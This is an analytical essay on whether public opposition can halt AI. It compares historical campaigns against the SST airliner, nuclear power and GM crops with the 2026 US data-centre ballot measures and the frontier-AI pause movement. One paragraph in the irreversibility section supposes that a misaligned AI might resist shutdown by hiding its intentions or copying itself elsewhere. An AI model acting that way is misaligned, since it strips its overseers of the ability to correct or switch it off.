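|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Yes: votes on funding | Yes: a referendum | Yes: federal law | Yes: EU permits and supermarkets |
| Elite division | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerable substitute | Yes: ordinary jets | Yes: other power stations | Partly: much of it was coal | Yes for food and seed, no for feed |
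| Few people depend on it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for planting, no for feed |
| Harm people can picture | Yes, without a trigger event | Yes, without a trigger event | Yes, with Fukushima as the trigger | Partly, with BSE as the trigger |
| Refusal does not look futile | Partly: Concorde was a rival | Yes | Yes | Yes for planting, no for feed |
| Enough time | Yes: before the first flight | Yes: before it started up | Yes: reactors can close at any age | Yes: before most farmers had planted any |

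All four cases had a decision point, divided elites and enough time. They also had, at least in part, a substitute and a harm people could picture. Few people depended on the technology in the two halts and in European GM farming, but many did in Germany, so a reversal can succeed even when many people depend on the technology. Foreign competition was a serious argument against refusal only for the airliner and GM feed, and Congress refused the airliner anyway.

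Each condition was also present in at least one case where opposition failed, so none is sufficient by itself. When France began its nuclear programme in 1974, it had a central decision point, few people who depended on nuclear power, no foreign rival that made refusal futile, and years before most of the reactors would open. French opponents could later point to the Chernobyl accident as well. American farmers had conventional seed as a substitute for genetically modified seed, and Sweden had a major party opposed to nuclear power.

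The conditions seem to work in combination, and division among elites matters most because it lets opponents use the others. But four successes and a few failures are too few to show how much each condition matters. Most of the conditions also come from the cases rated in the table, so they were likely to fit those cases well.

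## Public opposition to AI in 2026 and what it has stopped

In the United States, the opposition to AI that has succeeded in stopping something has so far mostly been to data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models and host much of the ordinary internet. Supporters say data centres bring economic growth, jobs and tax revenue, according to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026). Neighbours complain about electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. A separate, much smaller movement wants to pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

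### The votes of 3 November

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centres. Alex Lundry, who tracked these measures for the polling firm Redbud Consulting, counted 47 in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them. Its median share of the vote was about 77 percent.

Many news outlets instead reported 40 of 41, a count from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists Ballotpedia's measures by type, with four fewer moratoriums in Maine, one fewer advisory vote and one fewer ban than Lundry's totals. Maine's state government doesn't publish the results of local questions, so for *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) Redbud Consulting had to collect them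 from each town, which may be why a national list missed some. Ballotpedia's own figure of 46 out of 47, from *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), adds six earlier votes to the 41 in November.

The places that voted were not typical American towns, since in most of them opponents were already organised. In September, 31 of the 38 measures then known to Ballotpedia had reached the ballot through residents' petitions, according to the lobbying firm Duane Morris in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). Turnout was also small by national standards, at roughly 260,000 votes across all 47 measures. But opponents won in larger places too. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88 percent of more than 10,000 ballots favoured restrictions, and in Alhambra, a Californian city of 80,000, 83 percent voted to lock in the city's ban.

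In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents collected signatures to challenge the bonds that would finance a data centre, but on 1 December voters approved up to $55 billion of them, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). Builders were already at work there, and the vote did not decide whether the project would go ahead. Later in December, Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts.

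### How the wording changed the result

Lundry sorted the November measures by what they asked. The table gives the average share of the vote for the side favouring restriction.

| Type of measure | Number | For restriction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on data centres | 10 | 81 |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79 |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78 |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 74 |
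| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71 |
| Process rules for large developments | 5 | 51 |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87 percent of the vote. It requires the developer of a very large data centre to post a financial guarantee before receiving a tax break.

According to Lundry, people vote against a data centre they can picture but are less sure about a procedure. In Grove City, Ohio, a rule requiring voters' approval for very large developments passed with only 55 percent of the vote. In Sprigg Township, also in Ohio, the only way to get a say over a planned data centre was to adopt zoning for the whole township, and 53 percent voted to do so. Voters do not seem to have preferred the mildest restriction, since outright bans did slightly better than bans on large sites alone.

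The comparison is rough because different towns voted on different questions. Process rules also affect other businesses and landowners, so people had reasons to vote against them unrelated to data centres. A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, which Lundry cites, is a cleaner test because its questions differed only in how near the data centres were. Respondents split 40 to 40 percent on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town.

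The side seeking restrictions lost only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Voters there rejected a procedural rule by 325 to 105. It would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the rule would not have affected the data centre already under construction in Harwood, although headlines said the town had voted for data centres. The mayor, Blake Hankey, argued that the reviews would cost too much for such a small city and could burden other businesses.

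Harwood's residents learned of the data centre only about three weeks before construction began in September 2025, according to Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the rule. Hankey had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, Applied Digital, that July (Rogelberg, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, 2026). The rule's supporters blame a campaign against it for much of their defeat (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026). The result is weak evidence that Harwood wanted a data centre, because residents never voted on whether to have one.

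### Whether data centres moved votes for Congress

Most Americans don't want a data centre nearby, according to national polls. In NBC's exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports the same share from an exit poll, with 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed.

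It is much harder to tell how many people voted for a candidate because of the issue. When NBC asked how important AI and data centres were to people's vote for Congress, 56 percent called them a crucial or major factor. But respondents could give that answer for any number of issues, and 90 percent gave it for government corruption and 89 percent for the cost of living. The result therefore does not show that a majority considered data centres a top issue, which is how Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) interpreted it.

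A survey by the polling company TrueDot shows how much such figures depend on the wording of the question. TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters a few days before the election. OpenAI, which needs data centres to train and run its models, paid for the survey. TrueDot randomly split the sample in half and asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote; 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said yes.

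OpenAI's interest in making the opposition look weak is not a good reason to dismiss the experiment, because any slant in the sample would have affected both halves equally. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, and the gap was 24. The true figure may not be 33 percent, because people may also answer no to a yes-or-no question to get through it quickly. But the result does suggest discounting NBC's 56 percent, which came from a question more like TrueDot's first version.

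Only 3 percent of respondents to a TrueDot poll named data centres as the most important issue, which ranked them 14th of 15. Even that share could matter in a close race. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". If 3 percent of voters had switched from Husted to Brown over data centres, the margin would have moved by six points, enough to decide the election. The real number was probably far smaller, since many of the people who care most about the issue would have voted Democratic anyway.

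Analysts disagree about how much opposition to data centres affected the 2026 midterms. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) credits the issue with part of the Democrats' victory. Climate Power, an advocacy group, commissioned an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That advantage does not show that the issue won them votes. Lundry's view that data centres were a real issue but not the main one fits the evidence best.

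Politicians acted as though the issue could hurt them, whatever its effect on votes. In *American opposition to AI grows*, Alexander (2026) describes candidates of both parties using "data center" as an insult in the summer of 2026. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, issued standards for data centres to protect the grid, save water and pay their own costs.

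### Electricity bills or AI itself

Lundry argues that voters were mostly angry about the cost of living. They have no vote on grocery prices, but they can vote down a data centre that they expect to raise their electricity bill. In TrueDot's survey, 23 percent named higher bills as their main worry about data centres, compared with 15 percent each for harm from AI and strain on the grid, and 13 percent for water use. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to make their electricity more expensive.

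This reading suits OpenAI, since a company can offer to pay for power more easily than it can calm fears about its product. But polls that OpenAI did not fund also support it. In a July Fox News poll, opponents of data centres gave energy and water as their main reasons and mentioned dislike of AI far less often, as Alexander reports. Support for statewide moratoriums falls when companies promise to cover electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage, according to *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

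Some of the anger was about having no say. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who mentioned the data centres themselves. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Mahoney traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution and lack of public oversight around a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

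Worry about AI itself is also growing. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a September survey in which 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December 2025. Opinions of AI became much less favourable over the same months. Yet a majority said they used AI at least once a day, and respondents had mixed views of AI but overwhelmingly negative views of data centres.

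Supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement are the clearest sign that people can want AI developed without wanting a data centre near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55 percent of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent favoured a pause. But only 29 percent would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 40 percent would oppose it.

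### What opponents have blocked

The November votes stopped less than their margins suggest. The advisory votes stopped nothing by themselves. In four Illinois townships, at least 74 percent of voters opposed data centres, but officials can still approve them (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). Many of the bans were precautions in towns that had seen what happened to their neighbours.

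Votes on particular sites had more direct effects, though not always on an active project. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezoning of some 546 acres for data centres, but the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. In Ashville, Ohio, a similar majority rejected the terms that guided the village's negotiations with EdgeConneX over two data centres and a gas plant. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, voted against adding data centres to the permitted uses of a tract of land.

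Developers had been giving up sites before anyone voted. Heatmap, an energy news site, counted at least 25 American data centres that companies cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of investment blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Some projects in both counts might have been cancelled or delayed anyway, because developers often propose more sites than they intend to build and drop some for lack of power or customers.

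The two causes can be hard to separate even within one project. In an advisory vote, almost 80 percent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, told their council not to approve AI data centres. But the immediate threat to the data centre planned there is a lawsuit over $587 million in advance payments that the developers refuse to make. The payments are meant to keep the project's costs off other customers' bills. Hostility to higher bills gives utilities and regulators a reason to insist on such terms, much as protest once raised the cost of nuclear power.

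Several towns have adopted temporary pauses. Bloomington, Illinois, passed a six-month pause on large data centres in May and has since drafted rules for them. Statewide efforts have been less successful. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a state moratorium, according to the legislative tracking firm MultiState. In Ohio, campaigners failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July to put a constitutional ban on large data centres to a vote. They now aim for a vote in November 2027. Yet 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

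The next attempts will come from newly elected governors. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals until the legislature passes restrictions. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine have also called for pauses, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Democrats also took control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996.

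None of these governors takes office before January 2027, so their pledges have not yet stopped anything. They will have some freedom to act, because industry spending did little to defeat candidates like them. Political committees that favour faster AI development spent millions on the midterms but struggled to turn that money into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

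Construction has continued on a much larger scale than the cancellations. By September 2025 OpenAI and its partners had announced American sites with a planned capacity of almost 7 gigawatts, more than all the projects in Heatmap's count for that year. Some of those sites may never open, but the comparison covers only one company's programme. Ohio and Illinois, which held 28 of the 41 votes in Ballotpedia's count, each have more than 200 data centres in operation, and the local bans do not close them.

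Opposition has also changed the terms on which companies build. After the election, OpenAI and others began offering local benefits and describing their sites more attractively, according to Rogelberg. So far, opposition has achieved containment at most. Whether blocking sites can slow AI as a whole depends on how easily companies can build elsewhere.

### The movement to pause frontier AI

The pause movement objects to what AI developers are trying to make. Its first widely known demand came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including prominent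 AI researchers, but no leading laboratory stopped.

PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands that year, calls for an international treaty to stop companies from training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement.

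Far fewer people have protested. About 60 demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and in September a few activists went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's and Anthropic's offices. A couple of hundred marched past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026. By comparison, about 110,000 Germans protested on a single evening after Fukushima. Some of the anti-nuclear movements that Kolb studied won with modest numbers of protesters, but they had the support of a major party or of a public hostile to nuclear power.

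Measured support for a pause varies widely with the alternative offered. In a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, about half of American adults supported a pause on some AI research and a quarter opposed it. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute was campaigning for that position, and the condition is easy to agree with. CNBC asked people to choose between a pause and continued development while Congress works on regulations, so they could favour caution without stopping anything. Its lower figure of 27 percent covers only MAGA supporters, not the rest of the electorate.

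The 2023 letter probably had some effect on the agenda, since it introduced many people to the idea of a pause. But the movement has not stopped the training or release of a frontier model. No government has adopted the pause it wants, and the leading companies have kept releasing more capable systems.

The two kinds of opposition occasionally overlap. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with AI. Such a moratorium would serve both campaigns, but most of the November measures came from people worried about their own town. Those voters may be satisfied if a company moves the project or pays for its power, neither of which would help prevent superintelligence.

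### Evidence from other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with a median of 34 percent across 25 countries. Opponents in other countries have nevertheless stopped data centres, in some cases before the current AI boom.

One of the clearest victories was in Zeewolde, a small Dutch municipality where Meta planned the country's largest data centre. The council approved it in December 2021. In March 2022, a local party that opposed the project won the municipal election, while members of the national parliament pressed the government not to sell Meta the state-owned part of the site. Meta suspended the project that month and abandoned it in July. The Dutch government meanwhile restricted very large data centres to a few locations. Politicians were divided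 over the project, and the government could refuse to sell its land. Opponents objected to the use of land and renewable power rather than to AI.

In Chile, residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, fought a Google data centre over its use of water during a long drought. An environmental court partly withdrew the data centre's permit in February 2024, and that September Google said it would restart the process with a design that uses much less water. The campaign changed how Google proposed to build, and promises about electricity may similarly change how companies build in the United States.

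Ireland's halt was broader, but public opposition played a smaller part in it. From about 2021 the grid operator imposed a de facto moratorium on new data centres around Dublin because the grid was running short of capacity. By 2024 data centres used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new connections again, on condition that large data centres provide enough generation or storage to cover their own demand.

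## Which of the conditions hold for AI

How well AI meets the seven conditions depends on what its opponents want to stop. A town that refuses a data centre blocks one building. A pause on frontier AI would be a halt, because it concerns models that nobody has trained yet. Withdrawing the models people already use would be a reversal. The table rates each of these targets, and some ratings are open to dispute.

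| Condition | A data centre in one town | New frontier models | AI already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Yes: permits, power, sometimes a vote | Weak: chips could provide one, but no law requires a permit | Partly: companies can switch off their own models, not released copies |
| Elite division | Yes | Partly: company leaders disagree, but no major party wants a pause | No |
| Tolerable substitute | Yes: other sites | Partly: today's models | No |
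| Few people depend on it | Yes | Yes for users, no for investors | No |
| Harm people can picture | Yes | Partly: job losses more than catastrophe | Partly |
| Refusal does not look futile | Yes | No, without an agreement that includes China | No |
| Enough time | Usually | Doubtful | No, for released copies |

### Decision points

An AI developer needs sites, electricity, chips and money. Sites are the easiest of these to refuse, but also the easiest to replace. Suppose a company needs one data centre, and each town it approaches has an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. If it can try five towns, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent. With ten towns, it is 11 percent. Local refusals still cause delays and raise costs, and enough of them could do to data centres what lawsuits did to German reactors. A grid operator's refusal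 is harder to get around than a town's because it can cover a whole region, as happened around Dublin.

Money was the decision point for the American airliner because the government was paying most of the cost. Private companies pay for most of AI. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly on data centres, equipment and energy, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Investors could slow this spending sharply if they came to doubt the profits, but protesters have little influence over those doubts.

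The chip supply chain is the most promising decision point for anyone who wants to stop frontier models. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that at several stages of the chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. Training a leading model also takes so much computing power that a government could keep track of it. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, so it has some of the legal authority it would need. But the president controls most of that authority, and President Trump opposes a slowdown. Opponents of frontier AI are therefore in a similar position to French opponents of nuclear power, who had a central decision point to target but no influence over the people in charge of it.

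The default outcome also favours the developers. Congress ended the airliner by not paying for it, and European governments stopped GM crops by not approving them. No American law requires a permit to train a frontier model, so development continues when Congress does nothing. To stop it, opponents would need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. That would be a proactive success, which Kriesi considers rare.

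### Elite division

In the historical cases, the main manufacturers defended their products, whereas some of the people who build frontier AI have asked for limits on it. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

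The industry's agreement did not last. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company should make its own models safe. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to a handful of companies controlling it.

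Even the supporters want much less than the pause movement does. Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast", and Altman has said that pacing does not mean stopping. In the most concrete commitment so far, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops so that they can watch how the companies handle safety. In late November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Amodei published a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI as well as on whether they build it.

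Some campaigners do not trust these statements. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, for example, published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). They have grounds for suspicion, since a company in the lead gains if its rivals must slow down too, and small firms find safety rules harder to afford than large ones do. But the leaders' motives matter less to opponents than their words, because campaigners against frontier AI can now quote the companies, as campaigners against the airliner quoted the government's own departments.

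The division has not yet reached the people who could pass a law. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on 13 September Trump attributed the warnings to "negative forces" and said they concerned things that would not happen. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive, and calls significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

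Politicians face growing pressure from both left and right. Before the midterm elections, the progressive group Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A week later, a conservative-led group, Humans First, published what it called an America First AI policy (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. Few of the historical campaigns had such broad support so early.

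The industry is spending heavily on a campaign against politicians who want stricter rules. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. OpenAI's leaders are calling for limits while one of them, Brockman, helps to fund this campaign.

A pause on frontier AI would score about 1 in the United States on Kolb's 0-to-3 scale of elite conflict, because only individual politicians support it. Milder safety rules might score 2. In Kolb's nuclear data, 2 was the lowest score at which countries regularly lost part of their programme.

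### Substitutes and dependence

More than a billion people use AI, and many would resist losing it because they have no close substitute. A company that has rebuilt its customer service or programming around AI would have to hire and train people to replace it. Abandoning AI would therefore be much harder than Germany's exit from nuclear power, because German households still got the same electricity from other power stations.

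A halt on new models would not take away anything people already have. Someone who uses AI to draft letters could keep using the same model, so existing models would serve as a substitute for the new ones. Opponents of GM crops had a similar advantage when they blocked new seeds, because European farmers could keep planting the crops they already grew.

Two groups depend on future models. Investors and companies, which are organised and well funded, have made commitments that only much greater revenue can repay. The other group is patients whom better AI might cure, who cannot organise because they do not know that it might cure them. Amodei speaks for these patients in his September essay. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

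The distinction between present and future models will become less useful if people come to expect regular improvements. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely 2026) notes that people adopted ChatGPT faster than any earlier consumer software. American farmers also adopted GM soybeans quickly, and a ban soon had little chance.

### A harm people can picture

Higher electricity bills are the harm that has moved most voters, but they are a poor basis for a campaign against frontier models because a company can deal with them by paying for its own power. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has tried to link the two issues by calling for a stop to new data centres until there is a framework for "the existential harm AI poses to our society" (quoted in an editorial by vanden Heuvel, 2026).

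Job losses would connect the two more naturally. People can easily imagine losing their work, and the threat grows as models become more capable, so a worker who fears replacement has a direct reason to oppose the next model. Campaigners have noticed this. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the group Irreplaceable asked people to walk out on 20 October 2026. Its partners included National Nurses United and the environmental group Sunrise Movement. Lovely, who also wants a freeze, describes AI companies as racing to replace people with machines.

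An AI catastrophe is harder to picture than a nuclear one because none has happened. Reactor accidents were also rare, but people had seen photographs of Hiroshima and, later, Chernobyl. No AI incident has yet changed policy the way Fukushima changed Germany's nuclear policy. One still may, and the trigger need not involve the technology at all. BSE, for example, helped trigger opposition to GM food.

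Campaigners may not need to explain the catastrophe in detail. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, argues that opponents of GM crops and of experiments in cooling the planet talked mainly about injustice, and that journalists readily told the story as one of villains and victims. A few executives deciding everybody's future fits that story well. But campaigning on injustice may produce demands for fairer or more democratic AI, which developers could meet without slowing down.

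### Competition with China

Trump's main argument against slowing down is that "whoever wins with AI wins". He has also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China (Hsiao, 2026). Chinese state media called the same push an American strategy of containment, and European governments said halting AI was not an option.

The airliner's supporters made a similar argument about Concorde, and opponents answered that Concorde would lose money. Opponents of AI cannot confidently say the same about AI. They could answer that a dangerous system threatens whoever builds it, so neither country gains by building it first. This answer is strong only if the danger is loss of control. Slowing down unilaterally increases the danger that a rival will use obedient AI for war or espionage.

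A pause in the United States alone would have a limited effect. The best models with openly released weights are Chinese and only some months behind the American leaders. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would reach the American frontier within months of the pause and then pass it. Their pace may slow once they have no new American advances to copy. AI Impacts argues that copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, and that most innovation comes from a few clusters of skilled people and capital. But China already has skilled researchers and large companies, so having to invent more itself would delay its progress more than prevent it.

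The alternative is an agreement. Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments, though he acknowledges that China's cooperation would be hard to get. Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese experts together at the Capitol on 29 April 2026 and called for progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. Humans First takes a more confrontational approach and supports export controls and visa restrictions. Sanders and Humans First both want safer AI, but export controls that keep chips from China may make it less willing to sign a treaty.

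An international agreement matters more for AI than it did in any of the four cases. Austrians who opposed the reactor at Zwentendorf got what they wanted even though neighbouring countries built reactors. People who fear that AI could kill everyone would gain little from stopping it in only one country.

### Time

The table shows how long opponents took to stop the technology in each of the four cases. The last column adds that number of years to 2023, when the first protests for a pause in AI took place.

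| Case | First organised protest | Outcome | Years | Same span from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | Protests against GM soy, 1996 | Ministers' declarations, 1999 | 3 | 2026 |
| American airliner | Citizens League, 1967 | Congress refuses funds, 1971 | 4 | 2027 |
| Zwentendorf | Protest at Zwentendorf, 1970 | Referendum, 1978 | 8 | 2031 |
| German nuclear exit | Occupation at Wyhl, 1975 | Exit law, 2011 | 36 | 2059 |

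How long a campaign lasted depends heavily on when it is considered to have started. Harrison traces organised opposition to genetic engineering in Europe back to the 1980s, which would make that campaign more than ten years long. All four campaigns also succeeded, so they show only how long successful campaigns took, and a typical campaign may never win.

Forecasts of AI progress differ enough to change whether opponents have time to stop it. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported. The term means roughly a system that can do the thinking an ordinary person can. On that view, opponents have time only if they move as fast as the campaigns against GM crops and the airliner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about a more demanding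 milestone, AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. That would leave enough time for a campaign as long as any of the historical ones except Germany's.

Opponents have to act before AI becomes irreversible, and neither date marks that point exactly. It could come earlier, if a developer releases or loses control of a dangerous model, or later, if powerful systems remain easy to switch off.

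In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions are too slow to keep up with AI. He writes that four years earlier AI could hardly produce a sensible line of code, and that it now does most of the programming at the big AI companies. A bill that takes two years to pass could therefore cover models that nobody uses any more.

A movement that has made slow progress can still win quickly if it is ready when a major event occurs, as Germany's anti-nuclear movement was when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. Harrison draws the same lesson for AI, that organisations have to exist before the event that makes people join them. Until January 2029, a law to pause frontier AI would also need enough votes in Congress to override Trump's veto, unless he changes his mind.

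### Why irreversibility differs

A reactor stays shut down once its operator shuts it down. It stays in one place, takes years to build, and needs fuel and trained staff. If Germany had decided in 2015 that its 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes was a mistake, it could still have closed the reactors.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. When a company keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access, it can withdraw the model by switching it off. If the company publishes the weights or someone steals them, people can copy them in any country, and no later law can recall all the copies. GM seeds are the closest historical parallel because they also multiply, but they need a field and a season to do so, and inspectors can see the crop growing.

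A second difference is that an AI system might resist being switched off. A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would usually be less likely to achieve its goals if someone switched it off. A capable one could therefore have a reason to prevent that, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. If it is a real possibility, opponents cannot count on a reversal after an accident, as happened with nuclear power in Germany. Michael Dello, commenting on Harrison's essay, noted that people had already used most of the technologies it discusses before anyone restrained them, including nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and GM crops.

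A halt to AI would be easier to reverse than Germany's nuclear exit has been, because developers would still have the weights of their last models and the published research. They would need new chips and would have to rehire staff, but they would not have to rebuild anything like a dismantled reactor. This makes a pause less risky to try but also harder to maintain, since a government could end it almost as soon as it changed its mind.

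### Harrison's precedents

In 2023, when few people had studied whether protests against AI could work, Harrison looked for technologies that resembled AI in the forces behind them, such as corporate profit and rivalry between states, and in the reasons for restraint. Harrison covered six areas and estimated by how many percentage points protests raised the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate (points) |
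|---|---|
| Britain's tighter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's turn towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear exit | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties that followed Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
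| Kazakhstan's surrender of nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

CFCs are chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, that destroy ozone. The estimates are rough, and Harrison acknowledges in the essay having spent only two to four hours on each case and having taken part in protests against AI. Harrison at first assumed that each outcome had been certain once the protests took place. Jobst Heitzig, another commenter, pointed out that this overstated the effect of protest, because an event can happen without having been certain, and Harrison changed the definition.

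Some estimates of the protests' effect may still be too low. With the European protests, a moratorium on GM crops was almost certain. If the protests added at most 50 percentage points to its chance, the chance without them would have been about 50 percent or higher. That is hard to believe, because the rules required the Commission to keep approving crops. The German estimate is reasonable for the 2011 marches alone but too low for the whole movement, which had also produced the Green party.

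The GM case matters most to the argument. Harrison chose it because opinion turned within about three years, even though powerful companies expected large profits and no disaster had occurred. This is accurate, and it answers the claim that the public cannot defeat a rich industry. But the campaign succeeded through supermarkets that gained almost nothing from GM soy, and through a voting system that let a few governments block a crop. Frontier AI has no equivalent of either; its users value the product, and many pay for it. The campaign also contained GM crops rather than stopping them altogether.

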